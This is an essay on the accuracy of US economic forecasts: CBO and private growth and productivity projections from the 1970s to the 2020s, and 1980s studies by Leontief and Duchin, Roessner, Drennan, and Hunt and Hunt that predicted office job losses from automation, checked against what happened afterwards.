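Hours worked are the easiest part to forecast, because most of the people who will be working in ten years are already alive. The CBO took a population projection from the Social Security Administration, estimated what share of each age group would work or look for work, and subtracted normal unemployment. To forecast capital, the CBO assumed that national saving and borrowing from abroad pay for investment, so in its model a larger budget surplus meant more equipment and faster growth.

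Total factor productivity, the remainder, is harder to forecast. The CBO extended its trend since the last business-cycle peak in the model. Staff fitted straight-line trends to the data and let the slope change only at these peaks, so that they never compared a boom with a slump. In August 2001 the latest peak in the model was 1990, so the CBO projected the trend since 1990 forward to 2011.

The International Monetary Fund and the consulting firm Macroeconomic Advisers used similar methods, according to Arnold. The forecasters differed more in what they assumed about policy. The White House assumes that Congress will adopt the president's proposals. The CBO has to assume that current law, including scheduled changes, will stay in force. CBO (2025) gives the example of a tax deduction whose limit drops from $40,000 to $10,000 after 2029. Its forecast has to include the drop, however likely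 Congress is to cancel it. Private forecasters make their own guesses about what Congress will do.

### Why a trend forecast misses a turn

If productivity grows 1.5 percent a year for six years and then 3 percent a year, a forecaster who averages growth over the whole period will estimate the trend at 1.9 percent two years after the change and 2.1 percent after four. If the faster growth lasts, every projection made in that time will be too low. More careful measurement won't help, because the slow years still outnumber the fast ones. When growth later slows, the average will still include the boom years, so the projections will be too high.

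U.S. productivity grew 2.8 percent a year for 25 years, then slowed to about 1.5 percent a year from 1974. Most forecasters expected the old trend to return. The Congressional Budget Office's five-year growth forecasts from 1976 to 1979 were too high by an average of 2.3 percentage points a year. Judging them as forecasts is somewhat harsh, though, because the office presented those early figures as goals for the economy.

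The rule about business-cycle peaks made the problem worse in the 1990s. The expansion that began in 1991 lasted ten years, and the CBO's equations did not allow a new trend to start in the middle of it.

The CBO's staff knew this and added a correction for computers. They estimated how fast computers were improving from how fast their prices fell relative to other business prices, then multiplied that rate by computers' share of business output. After 1995 computer prices fell about 15 percentage points a year faster than before. If computers made up 1.5 percent of output, that would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. The correction let the CBO include some of the speed-up in its projection before the cycle ended, but it also required the CBO to forecast computer prices.

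In another refinement, the CBO began to count software and communications equipment as separate kinds of capital, which raised its estimate of capital growth in the 1990s by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Arnold reports that this barely changed estimated potential output, because estimated total factor productivity fell to offset it. The figures for past output had not changed, so attributing more growth to capital left less to attribute to productivity. A much more detailed account of past growth can therefore leave the forecast unchanged.

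### Too low in the 1990s

The method worked well while the trend held. On revised figures, the five-year forecasts that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) made from 1985 to 1991 missed annual growth by less than 0.2 percentage points on average, but the next six were much less accurate. The table uses CBO figures for average annual growth in real output.

| Five years | CBO | White House | Blue Chip | Actual |
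|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–96 | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 1993–97 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 1994–98 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1995–99 | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 1996–2000 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| 1997–2001 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 3.4% |

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) underestimated growth by about 1.2 percentage points a year on average, and the White House and Blue Chip by about 1.1. The forecast of early 1996 was the worst, and by 2000 the economy was about 10 percent larger than the CBO had expected. Later revisions to GDP explain some of the gap, but the CBO judged the errors after 1996 significant even allowing for those revisions. Because the six periods in the table overlap, their errors reflect the same long stretch of unexpectedly fast growth and are not separate failures.

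Forecasters were slow to change their minds. In early 1997, 1998 and 1999, the CBO predicted growth over the next two years of 2.1, 2.3 and 2.0 percent. Actual growth was 4.4, 4.2 and 4.1 percent. After two years of growth above 4 percent, the CBO still predicted about half that rate, and the private forecasters were only slightly more optimistic.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) made the same error about productivity itself. In 1997 it projected that output per hour outside farming would grow 1.2 percent a year from 1996 to 2006, and Wyatt puts the actual rate at 2.6 percent. At that rate, output per hour rises 29 percent in ten years instead of 13 percent, and ends about 15 percent above the projected level. The projection wasn't especially pessimistic for its time. Official figures then put recent productivity growth below 1 percent a year, so 1.2 percent may even have looked like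 an improvement.

Yet the Bureau's projection of 137.3 million payroll jobs in 2006 was only 0.8 percent too high, because output also grew faster than projected and nearly offset the error in productivity. Someone who knew in 1997 what productivity would be, but kept the Bureau's projection of output, would have predicted about an eighth less work in 2006 and been badly wrong. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of job losses that assumes productivity will rise but output will not change in response.

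Errors in forecasting real growth affected budget forecasts less than their size suggests. The government taxes incomes in current dollars, and forecasters who expected too little growth also expected too much inflation, so the two errors partly offset each other. For 1996 to 2000, the CBO underestimated real growth by 2.0 percentage points a year but growth in current dollars by only 1.0.

Revenue rose further above the forecast because the CBO also underestimated the share of output going to wages and profits, which the government taxes most heavily. In early 1995 it expected that share to fall by 0.3 percentage points over two years, but the share rose by 1.7. One cause was that employers began paying a smaller part of workers' compensation in untaxed benefits, such as health insurance. That part had grown for decades before 1994, and a better productivity forecast would not have predicted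 the reversal.

### Greenspan's argument in 1996

In 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued correctly, and earlier than most, that the official figures showing slow productivity growth were wrong. Unemployment had fallen to a level at which most economists expected inflation to rise, and the usual response would have been to raise interest rates.

He started from company accounts. Businesses reported rising profits although they were barely raising prices and their workers' pay was not falling. A firm that earns more on each sale at the same price and wage must be getting more output from each hour of work. Firms also kept ordering large amounts of high-technology equipment, which they would have been unlikely to do if their earlier purchases had been a waste.

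Greenspan also had his staff break down the productivity figures by type of business. Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman, two Federal Reserve economists, found that productivity in corporations had been growing at a reasonable rate. But in unincorporated businesses, many of them in services, measured output per hour had been falling for decades. Greenspan found this hard to believe because these businesses were still making money. He thought it more likely that statisticians had overstated the rise in service prices and so understated output.

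Two other members of the Federal Reserve's board, Laurence Meyer and Janet Yellen, were doubtful. They thought that such low unemployment would probably push up inflation. Meyer recounts in his memoir, *A Term at the Fed* (2004), that they went to see Greenspan before the September 1996 meeting to warn him that rates might have to rise. At the meeting the committee left its rate at 5.25 percent. It raised the rate by a quarter of a point the following March and then not again until June 1999.

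Inflation fell. Consumer prices rose 1.9 percent a year in 1997 and 1998, when the CBO and Blue Chip had predicted 2.9 percent and the White House 2.7. Productivity growth also picked up strongly, even in the official figures. Greenspan was right about both, contrary to the standard forecast.

Greenspan reached the right conclusion, but some of his evidence was weak. The error in service prices was decades old, so it could not show that productivity was speeding up. Low inflation had several causes. Arnold gives faster productivity growth as the most important, but also lists cheaper computers, cheaper imports and a sharp slowdown in medical costs. Profits and equipment orders were better evidence, because both had changed recently. Greenspan was deciding what to do about interest rates over the next few months, and he didn't say how fast productivity would grow or for how long, so his success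 can't be scored in the same way as a ten-year projection.

### Too high after 2000

By early 2000, official forecasters had become more optimistic about growth. The CBO raised its two-year forecast of growth in current dollars to 4.9 percent, one percentage point above the previous year's forecast. Actual growth was 4.3 percent. This was the CBO's first overestimate on this measure since its early 1992 forecast, and it came as the expansion was ending.

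Academic economists made longer projections. *Projecting Productivity Growth* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2002) projected that labor productivity would grow 2.21 percent a year over the next decade, with a range of 1.33 to 2.92 percent depending mainly on how long the rapid progress in making computers and chips continued. *Information Technology and Productivity* (Oliner and Sichel, 2002) estimated that productivity would grow 2 to 2.75 percent a year once the economy reached a steady path, with each kind of output and capital growing at a constant rate. By 2003 even Robert Gordon, who had been sceptical in 1999, accepted that trend productivity growth had risen well above its rate before 1995.

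Productivity grew much more slowly than this after 2004, averaging 1.4 percent a year from 2006 to 2022 according to the Congressional Budget Office. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh's central figure was about 0.8 percentage points above that average, and Oliner and Sichel's range was 0.6 to 1.35 points above it. Only the pessimistic end of Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh's range was close.

The 2002 projections covered the next ten years, and productivity grew about 3.5 percent a year up to 2004. Three years at that rate followed by seven at 1.6 percent average about 2.2 percent, very close to Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh's central projection. The comparison is approximate because they measured a somewhat broader economy. They were right about the decade's average despite misjudging the trend, because an unexpected surge at the start made up for an unexpected slump later. The same projection made in 2005,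 after the surge, would have been too high.

In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office projected surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011, expecting the economy to grow about 3 percent a year. Later that month Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told the Senate Budget Committee that faster productivity growth had helped to make these surpluses likely, and that there was room to cut taxes as well as pay down debt. The government instead ran deficits totalling about $6.1 trillion over those years, so the projection was off by about $11.7 trillion.

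In 2012 the CBO attributed about 72 percent of that difference to new laws, which cut taxes and raised spending and were not forecasting errors in the ordinary sense. It attributed about 27 percent to the economy and technical factors together. Technical factors are all other changes that affect the budget, such as a given amount of income yielding less tax than expected. The CBO didn't separate the two, so slower growth accounts for at most about $3.2 trillion. More than half of that amount came in 2009 to 2011, after the financial crisis. A mistaken belief in a permanently higher productivity trend can therefore explain only a small part of the missing surplus, although the belief probably made the tax cuts easier to pass.

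In 1997 the BLS projected that the federal budget would be almost exactly balanced in 2006. The economy then grew faster than it had projected, which should have produced a surplus, but the 2006 deficit was $201 billion.

The CBO's method also contained a feedback loop that could make an optimistic forecast even more optimistic. In its model, a larger projected surplus raised national saving, which raised investment and growth, which raised the projected surplus further. When the surplus disappeared, the investment it was supposed to finance disappeared too.

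### Learning a trend from noisy data

Forecasters were late in both directions, which might mean that they were careless, or that a change of trend is hard to see while it is happening. Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams examined this in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2007). They assumed that growth in any period is the sum of a trend, which moves slowly, and noise, which doesn't last. The forecaster sees only the sum, and revises the estimated trend by a fixed fraction of each surprise:

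new estimate = old estimate + k × (latest growth − old estimate)

The best value of k depends on how much the trend moves compared with the noise. If q is the variance of the trend's yearly changes divided by the variance of the noise, the best k is (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2. For example, if noise typically moves annual growth by 1.5 percentage points and the trend typically shifts by 0.15 points a year, q is 0.01 and k is about 0.1, so the forecaster should ignore about nine-tenths of every surprise.

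Edge, Laubach and Williams estimated a rule of this kind from the data available at the time, and found that it closely matched the long-run productivity forecasts that economists published in the 1970s and 1990s. In their model, if everyone had recognised a higher productivity trend immediately, people would have felt richer and worked less, and investment would have fallen. With slow learning, employment and investment both boomed, as they did in the late 1990s. This suggests that firms and households were no quicker than the forecasters to recognise the change.

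A rough calculation shows how one rule produces both errors. It uses a k of 0.1, a starting estimate of 1.5 percent in 1996, and productivity growth of 3 percent a year from 1997 to 2005 and 1.4 percent a year afterwards. These growth rates are approximately the averages the CBO reports.

| End of year | Estimated trend | Growth over the following years |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
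| 2002 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 2005 | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The estimate is highest in 2005, just as the boom ends. For 2002 it is 2.2 percent, the same as the projection Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh had made with a much more elaborate method. The match shouldn't be given too much weight, because a different value of k would have produced a different estimate.

A forecaster who chose a larger k would react faster to both real and false changes. With k at 0.3, the estimate would have reached 2.6 percent by the end of 2000. But the same forecaster would have announced a boom in 1992, when productivity jumped as the economy recovered from recession, and withdrawn the claim in 1993, when productivity barely grew.

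The CBO's published tables allow a fairly strict test of whether the official forecasters beat a naive forecast in the early 1990s, because the tables include growth in 1987 dollars, the measure in use at the time.

| Five years | Naive forecast | CBO | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–96 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 1993–97 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 1994–98 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 1995–99 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 3.8% |

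The CBO's model, which treats population, saving and several kinds of capital separately, gave almost the same forecast as carrying forward the growth of the previous decade. The model has other uses, such as showing how a tax change would affect growth, but it did not predict the boom any earlier than the simpler method did.

Private forecasters did no better, although their clients had money at stake. The White House came slightly closer than the CBO in most of these years, but its five-year forecasts made from 1976 to 1997 were too high by 0.4 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the CBO. Its usual optimism could make its forecasts more accurate in a boom without reflecting better judgment. Some of the 50 individuals behind the Blue Chip average probably came closer too, but in a group that large, some could do so by chance.

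Probably no one could have done much better from the growth figures alone. Greenspan did better by using other information. Computer prices were another possible source, since they began to fall faster around 1995 and economists could see this within a year or two. But a forecaster who noticed both signs would have had no obvious way to tell that the boom would end around 2005.

The same difficulty returned in 2026. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck notes that labor productivity grew about 2.5 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while total factor productivity grew only 0.07 percent by a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure. That measure removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. Luck takes the gap as a sign that the gain in labor productivity may be temporary. The comparison is a little unfair,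 because total factor productivity leaves out the gains from extra equipment, which were a large part of the boom in the late 1990s.

### The typical error at five years

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) still evaluates its own forecasts, most recently in a July 2025 report that also covers the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The June 2023 edition covers five-year forecasts made from 1979 to 2018. Its main measure is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight. The figures are in percentage points of real growth a year.

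| | CBO | White House | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (bias) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average absolute error | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Root mean square error | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

An error of 1.1 percentage points a year means the economy is about 6 percent larger or smaller than expected after five years. The two-year forecasts are less accurate, with a root mean square error of 1.3 points for the CBO, because recessions and recoveries partly cancel out over five years, while a two-year period can fall entirely within a recession.

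The forecasts show little sign of improvement. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had a root mean square error of 0.9 percentage points for forecasts made from 1979 to 1997. Adding forecasts from two more decades, which brought better data and computers but also a financial crisis and a pandemic, raised the error to 1.1 points. The CBO lists recessions and changes in productivity trends among the main causes of its errors, and says that forecasters can usually identify such shifts in productivity only several years afterwards.

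The CBO now uses this record to attach probabilities to its forecasts, which it did not do in the 1990s. In February 2023 it expected the economy to grow 1.9 percent a year over five years. Based on its past errors, including those in its forecasts from the late 1970s, it estimated about a two-thirds chance that growth would be between 0.6 and 3.1 percent. Productivity growth in the boom years was about 1.5 percentage points higher than in the decades before. If it rose by that much again immediately and everything else matched the forecast, economic growth would be about 3.4 percent, just above the range.

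## Models of the 1980s that predicted the loss of office jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics badly underestimated productivity but came close to the right number of jobs for 2006, because output rose as well. Researchers who forecast office employment in the early 1980s mostly assumed that computers would not affect the growth of output. They estimated how much labor computers would save and concluded that employers would need far fewer clerks than the past trend implied.

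Office work was a reasonable place to look for job losses. Clerical workers, including secretaries, typists, bookkeepers, bank tellers and cashiers, had risen from just under a tenth of all employees in 1940 to a fifth in 1980, and nearly 80 percent of them were women, according to the National Research Council's *Recent Trends in Clerical Employment* (1987). When companies first installed computers in offices, earlier forecasters often expected the machines to displace large numbers of clerks, but clerical jobs rose from about 10 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980 (Riche 1982). Then in 1982, during a deep recession and just as word processors were spreading, clerical employment fell, which it had rarely done in the previous 25 years.

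Science for the People's *Unionized or Computerized* repeated a Business Week estimate that employers would eventually automate about 38 million of the country's 50 million white-collar jobs. Nobody can judge the accuracy of that estimate because it has no date. Three university studies gave both numbers and dates.

### Leontief and Duchin's model

Wassily Leontief won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973 for developing input-output analysis. An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. To build more cars, carmakers need more steel, and steelmakers need more coal and electricity. An economist can use the table to trace these purchases through the economy and add up the workers needed at each step.

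In *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963–2000* (1984), Leontief and Faye Duchin, both at New York University, used such tables to forecast jobs by occupation. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, examined the study closely for the Upjohn Institute, an employment research organisation in Michigan. By their account, the calculation went roughly as follows:

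1. Take the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of final demand, which is what households, governments and other end users will buy from each industry.
2. Work out how much every industry must produce to meet that demand, including the extra computers and machinery that firms will need.
3. Estimate how many workers of each occupation an industry will need per unit of output once it has adopted computers, robots and similar equipment.
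4. Multiply output by workers per unit, and add up the results across industries.

Leontief and Duchin repeated the calculation under four sets of assumptions.

| Scenario | Assumption |
|---|---|
| S1 | No further automation after 1980 |
| S2 | Computers and related equipment continue to spread |
| S3 | They spread faster than in S2 |
| S4 | As S3, but with total output reduced until the expected labor force can produce it |

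In the first three scenarios the economy needed more workers than the country would have, so Leontief and Duchin added a fourth, S4. Hunt and Hunt used S4 for all their comparisons, and the figures below also come from it. S4 assumes full employment, so it could show which occupations would grow or shrink, but not whether computers would cause unemployment.

### A boom in farm work

In Leontief and Duchin's model, only computers and related equipment could raise productivity. Most farm work had little use for computers, so a farm worker in the model produced about as much in 1995 as in 1980. The model therefore projected that farm employment, which had been falling for decades, would rise 46 percent between 1982 and 1995 as demand for food grew. For similar reasons, it projected that professional jobs would rise 59 percent and service jobs 55 percent.

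Hunt and Hunt called the farm boom an artifact of the model and said no one really expected it. But the rule also lowered the forecast for clerks, because S4 fits output to the labor force. Suppose an economy has 20 clerks and 80 other workers. Demand grows by half, computers cut the number of clerks needed per unit of output by a third, and the other workers become no more productive. Meeting demand would then take 20 clerks and 120 other workers, or 140 people. If the labor force has grown only to 120, output must fall by a seventh, which reduces the number of clerks to about 17.

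If the other workers become 20 percent more productive, the same output takes 20 clerks and 100 others. The labor force is large enough, and no clerical jobs disappear. The first version lost three jobs because it assumed that everyone else's productivity had stopped growing. Hunt and Hunt wanted a baseline in which each industry's productivity kept rising at its past rate, which would have avoided this problem.

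### The typing assumptions

Leontief and Duchin assumed that a word processor would save 80 percent of the labor in typing, so a typist with one would do five times as much work per hour. They also assumed that 70 percent of typists would have one by 1990. If those typists had been doing 70 percent of the typing, the average time per document would fall by 56 percent (0.70 × 0.80). Each document would then take 44 percent of the old time, and offices would have to produce 2.3 times as many documents (1 / 0.44) to keep every typist employed.

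Leontief and Duchin expected no lasting increase of that kind. They thought managers would ask for extra drafts at first, but that a well-run office could stop this.

For secretaries the saving is smaller, because they do other things besides typing. Leontief and Duchin assumed that 24 percent of secretaries typed full time and that the remaining 76 percent typed for a fifth of their time. Typing therefore took up 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.20 = 0.39 of all secretarial hours. Cutting that by 56 percent saves 22 percent of the total. To keep all secretaries employed, the whole of their work would have to grow by 28 percent, which an economy growing 2.5 percent a year manages in ten years. If only the typing grew, documents would again have to multiply 2.3 times. (Leontief and Duchin expected networks of office machines to save secretaries additional time, which this calculation leaves out.)

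The 80 percent figure came from an unsigned 1978 article in *Administrative Management*, a trade magazine, which reported that word processing raised output by 500 to 1,000 percent. Leontief and Duchin also cited studies that found savings of up to 50 percent, one of them at a Wall Street law firm, and a report of 20 percent savings at a research organisation. Their choice of the highest figure makes a large difference, and Hunt and Hunt complained that Leontief and Duchin did not explain why the others were less plausible.

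| Labor saved by a word processor | Fall in typing time per document | Growth in documents needed to keep all typists | Fall in secretaries' hours for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 2.3 times | 22% |
| 50% | 35% | 1.5 times | 14% |
| 20% | 14% | 1.2 times | 5% |

Leontief and Duchin also assumed the same rate of adoption for every industry and every size of firm. Banks and insurers already had many of the machines and could not make the same savings again. If a small firm's only secretary had 22 percent less work, the firm would probably give the secretary other tasks rather than cut the job.

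### How the forecast turned out

The best outcome data come from Alpert and Auyer's *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (2003). The data cover different years from the forecast and define some occupations differently, so the table can show only whether the forecast was roughly right about the direction and size of changes. Several outcomes combine occupations that Alpert and Auyer list separately.

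| Occupation | Leontief and Duchin's forecast, 1982–95 | Actual change, 1988–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | +34% | +22% |
| Clerical workers, including cashiers | −1.4% | +18% |
| Secretaries and typists | −7% | −12% |
| Bank tellers | −18.2% | +6% |
| Telephone operators | 0% | −16% |
| Cashiers | +39% | +42% |
| Farm workers | +46% | −17% |

Leontief and Duchin's total for 1995 was 143.8 million jobs. By the Bureau's count the country reached that number in 2000, five years later.

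Leontief and Duchin were wrong about clerical workers as a group, the part of their forecast that mattered most to the debate about offices. They expected clerical jobs to decline slightly while the rest of the economy boomed, but clerical jobs grew nearly as fast as other jobs. Extending past growth would not have done much better. Hunt and Hunt report that the country added about 4 million clerical jobs from 1972 to 1982, an increase of nearly 30 percent. Continuing at that rate to 1995 gives an increase of about 38 percent, which is too high by roughly as much as Leontief and Duchin's forecast was too low.

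Bank tellers are the clearest case of a job that seemed certain to disappear. Leontief and Duchin expected cash machines to reduce the number of tellers from 494,000 in 1982 to 404,000 in 1995, even allowing for small banks being slower to buy the machines. The Bureau counted 522,000 tellers in 1988 and 555,000 in 2000. If the 1995 figure lay between those two, the forecast was about a quarter too low. In 1986 customers used cash machines mostly for withdrawals, which are only part of a teller's work. A common explanation for the later growth is that branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them.

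The forecast for secretaries and typists was much more accurate. Leontief and Duchin listed 4.95 million secretaries in 1982, a number so large that it probably includes typists. If it does, they predicted that employment in the two occupations together would fall 7 percent. It fell 12 percent between 1988 and 2000.

### Roessner's expert panels

J. David Roessner and a team at Georgia Tech studied only banking and insurance, but looked further ahead. They reported to the Department of Labor in 1984 and published the work a year later as *The Impact of office automation on clerical employment, 1985-2000*. They relied on expert opinion about what machines would be able to do, rather than on an economic model.

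The team first drew up a forecast of office technology and questioned eight experts from each industry about it in two rounds. This was a small version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, then answer again after seeing what the group said. The team next divided each clerical job into six functions, such as entering, processing and communicating information, and estimated how much labor machines would save on each. Finally, they estimated the amount of work to be done by extending past growth in banking and insurance along a straight line.

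| Thousands of clerical workers | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, if methods stayed as in 1980 | 1,100 | 1,551 | 2,001 |
| Banking, after labor savings | 1,100 | 1,261 | 824 |
| Insurance, if methods stayed as in 1980 | 924 | 1,124 | 1,324 |
| Insurance, after labor savings | 924 | 919 | 568 |

Roessner estimated labor savings in banking of 19 percent by 1990 and 59 percent by 2000. Most of the savings depended on two breakthroughs. Roessner expected machines that read text and understand speech to be in widespread use by 1992, and artificial intelligence to produce "self-generating" software by 1998.

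Speech recognition and machine vision developed later than Roessner expected. Handel's *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work* dates their rapid advances to after about 2010. Roessner was right that these technologies would matter, but was about two decades early, so the forecast of jobs in 2000 was wrong.

Alpert and Auyer count the clerical occupations most closely tied to banking and insurance, though they give no clerical totals for the two industries. Combined employment of tellers, new-accounts clerks, loan and credit clerks and statement clerks grew about 6 percent from 1988 to 2000. Employment of clerks who handle insurance claims and policies grew 21 percent. Roessner had expected clerical employment to fall by about 35 percent in banking and 38 percent in insurance during the 1990s alone. The comparison leaves out the secretaries and typists who worked for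 banks and insurers, some of whom probably lost their jobs. But tellers were more than a third of Roessner's bank clerks, and his figures imply that their number would fall from about 411,000 in 1980 to 290,000 in 2000, little more than half of the Bureau's count for 2000.

In 1986, Hunt and Hunt saw a warning sign in the forecast by Roessner's team, which expected nearly the same time saving in every clerical job, with tasks in 2000 taking 39 to 47 percent as long as in 1980. Yet technology had affected office jobs unevenly in the past. From 1970 to 1978, telephone operators' share of bank employment fell by 60 percent, while computer operators' share more than doubled. Hunt and Hunt suspected that the model's functions, such as "input", were too general to capture the differences between jobs.

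### Drennan's extrapolation

Matthew Drennan of Columbia University made the simplest forecast in 1983. He assumed that six industries with many office workers, including banking, insurance and business services, would each return to their 1969–79 growth rates after the recession. He also assumed that each occupation's share of an industry's workforce would keep changing as it had from 1970 to 1978. Clerical workers' share had been falling slowly, so he forecast that clerical jobs would grow by 34 percent from 1978 to 1990, while all jobs in the six industries would grow by 45 percent.

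Drennan also published a version in which productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster and clerical jobs rose by only 25 percent. Hunt and Hunt objected that he had left output unchanged in this version, ignoring the possibility that more productive banks would cut their prices or attract more business.

Drennan got the direction right for the country as a whole, though no one seems to have published matching figures for his six industries. Clerical jobs, excluding cashiers, grew 15.8 percent from 1988 to 2000, compared with 21.7 percent for all jobs. His method did not use any forecast of future technology, and it predicted clerical work better than either of the studies that examined the technology in detail. However, it could not have predicted a sudden change, and he had to assume that none was coming.

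### Hunt and Hunt's alternative

Hunt and Hunt found "no persuasive evidence" that clerical jobs would decline significantly. They thought Leontief and Duchin, as well as Roessner, had overestimated both how quickly offices would buy the new machines and how much labor each machine would save. Equipment breaks down, staff need training, and software needs maintenance, all of which reduce the labor saved.

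Their more important objection was that demand would grow. If office machines really cut costs that much, banks and insurers would charge less, sell more, and invent services that nobody had been able to offer before. By Roessner's own figures, a labor saving of 59 percent meant that banks would have needed 2.4 times as much work as in 1980 to keep all their clerks. Roessner already expected 1.8 times as much, so a third more work than he expected would have been enough to prevent any decline in their number.

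Hunt and Hunt also argued that companies used more information per unit of output every decade. When revising a document on a word processor takes almost no work, people revise more often and send out more form letters and statistical reports. The Office of Technology Assessment took a similar view in *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a report written for Congress. The agency expected computers to lower the cost of information and people to find new uses for it, so the number of office jobs would depend on whether demand or productivity grew faster.

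Some evidence for this came from finance, which invested heavily in office machines. Clerical workers' share of the industry's jobs began to fall between 1972 and 1982, but growth of the industry and the economy added more than six times as many clerical jobs as the falling share removed.

Hunt and Hunt's judgments about the following decade were specific enough to compare with what happened from 1988 to 2000, although they did not build a numerical model of their own.

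| Hunt and Hunt's forecast | Actual change, 1988–2000 |
|---|---|
| Clerical jobs overall: average growth or slightly less | +16%, against +22% for all jobs |
| Back-office jobs: growth well below average | File clerks +10%, bookkeeping clerks −6% |
| Jobs dealing with customers: average growth or better | Receptionists +64%, cashiers +42% |
| Secretaries: slow growth, but a definite increase | No change |
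| Computer-related clerical jobs: rapid growth | Computer operators −12% |
| Bank tellers: too uncertain to predict | +6% |

Hunt and Hunt were right about the total number of clerical jobs and about which kinds would do well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expected clerical jobs to grow, and its forecast was much closer than those of the pessimists. Hunt and Hunt's worst mistake was about computer operators, whose numbers had risen from under a thousand in 1950 to more than 400,000 in 1980. They expected this growth to continue, but the occupation shrank as computers became easier to run.

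Hunt and Hunt's forecast holds up less well after 2000. Handel finds that from 2003 clerical workers' share of employment fell steadily, by about 1.8 percentage points a decade. Alpert and Auyer put the share at 17.8 percent in 2000. If it fell at Handel's rate from that level, total employment would have to grow by about 11 percent in a decade to keep the number of clerical workers constant. Total employment grew more slowly than that in the decade after 2003, which included a severe recession, so clerical employment probably fell. But Hunt and Hunt were forecasting about ten years ahead and thought it folly to look 15 or 20 years ahead, so they did not claim to know what would happen in this period.

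### Warnings of mass unemployment

Leontief was more pessimistic in his essays than in his models. In a 1982 *Scientific American* essay, he argued that machines were now replacing the human nervous system as well as human muscle, so the past was no longer a reliable guide, and labor would not remain the main factor of production. He also saw unemployment rising from each business cycle to the next. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the American unemployment rate was above 10 percent from September 1982, the month the essay appeared, until June 1983. It then fell to 5.5 percent or less in several later periods, including the late 1980s and the mid-1990s.

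In a 1983 newsletter article, Leontief compared workers with horses. When tractors arrived, farmers could not make horses worth keeping by feeding them fewer oats, and Leontief feared that lower wages would not save workers' jobs either. He said this was already happening in banking and secretarial work. The comparison works only if displaced workers have nothing else to offer. Horses had few uses besides pulling and carrying, but a typist could become a receptionist or an insurance clerk, both growing occupations. Workers also buy things, unlike horses, so cheaper production can lead them to demand new services.

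*The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (Leontief and Duchin, 1986) was more cautious than the essay. It concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy adjusted well enough. The forecast was correct, but the book's model gives it little support because it assumes full employment.

Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on economics, made the best-known prediction of the 1990s in *The End of Work* (1995). He expected information technology to eliminate tens of millions of jobs and raise unemployment around the world. He thought factory, retail and wholesale workers would suffer most, while a small elite of managers and knowledge workers would take the gains. In the United States, total employment rose from 118 million in 1988 to 144 million in 2000, and unemployment was 4.6 percent in 2006. Alpert and Auyer's figures for 1988 to 2000 also contradict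 him on the occupations he thought most exposed. The number of retail salespeople grew 10 percent, and the number of machine operators, assemblers and laborers grew 14 percent. Rifkin wrote about the world and these figures cover only the United States, but it was adopting the technology as fast as almost any other country.

Handel lists waves of such warnings in the 1930s, the 1950s and early 1960s, the 1980s and early 1990s, and the 2010s. Each came during or after a weak period for jobs, and a boom followed each one. He thinks the forecasters mistook a temporary slump for a permanent effect of technology. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) likewise notes that over the twentieth century unemployment did not increase and the share of the population in work did not fall. However, that share can hold steady while men leave paid work if enough women enter it.

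Leontief was more accurate about who would gain. He warned that machinery would not benefit everyone equally and that markets might no longer distribute income acceptably. Conversable Economist credits him with foreseeing the later rise in inequality and the worsening prospects of less skilled workers. Economists still disagree about how much of that rise came from computers, and Handel describes rival explanations such as weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage.

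### The jobs that did disappear

The pessimists were right about typists. The Bureau counted 985,000 typists and word processors in 1988 and 482,000 in 2000, a fall of 51 percent. The number of typists had already fallen by 23 percent in the 1970s, but at that rate it would have fallen by only about 27 percent between 1988 and 2000. Leontief and Duchin had assumed that machines would save 56 percent of the labor, with no lasting growth in the work. This was close to the actual loss, though they expected it by 1990.

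Their prediction about typists may have been right for the wrong reason. In their calculation, typists lose work because each typist becomes five times as fast. It seems more likely that typists lost work because managers and professionals began typing their own letters once they had computers on their desks. Some of the loss may also reflect a change in job titles. The number of general office clerks increased by 673,000 over the same period, and some of them surely did work that a typist would have done in 1980. Alpert and Auyer nonetheless conclude that the Bureau had underestimated the effect of automation on secretaries, stenographers and typists.

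Other office jobs shrank with much less publicity. The number of telephone operators fell by about 16 percent, although Leontief and Duchin had expected no change, and the number of typesetting machine operators fell by two-thirds. Bank teller jobs eventually declined as well. A table in *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019) lists about 327,000 tellers, roughly 40 percent below the Bureau's figure for 2000. The two numbers come from different series, so the size of the fall is uncertain. If the 40 percent figure is even approximately right, Leontief and Duchin correctly predicted that teller jobs would decline, but the decline began after their forecast period.

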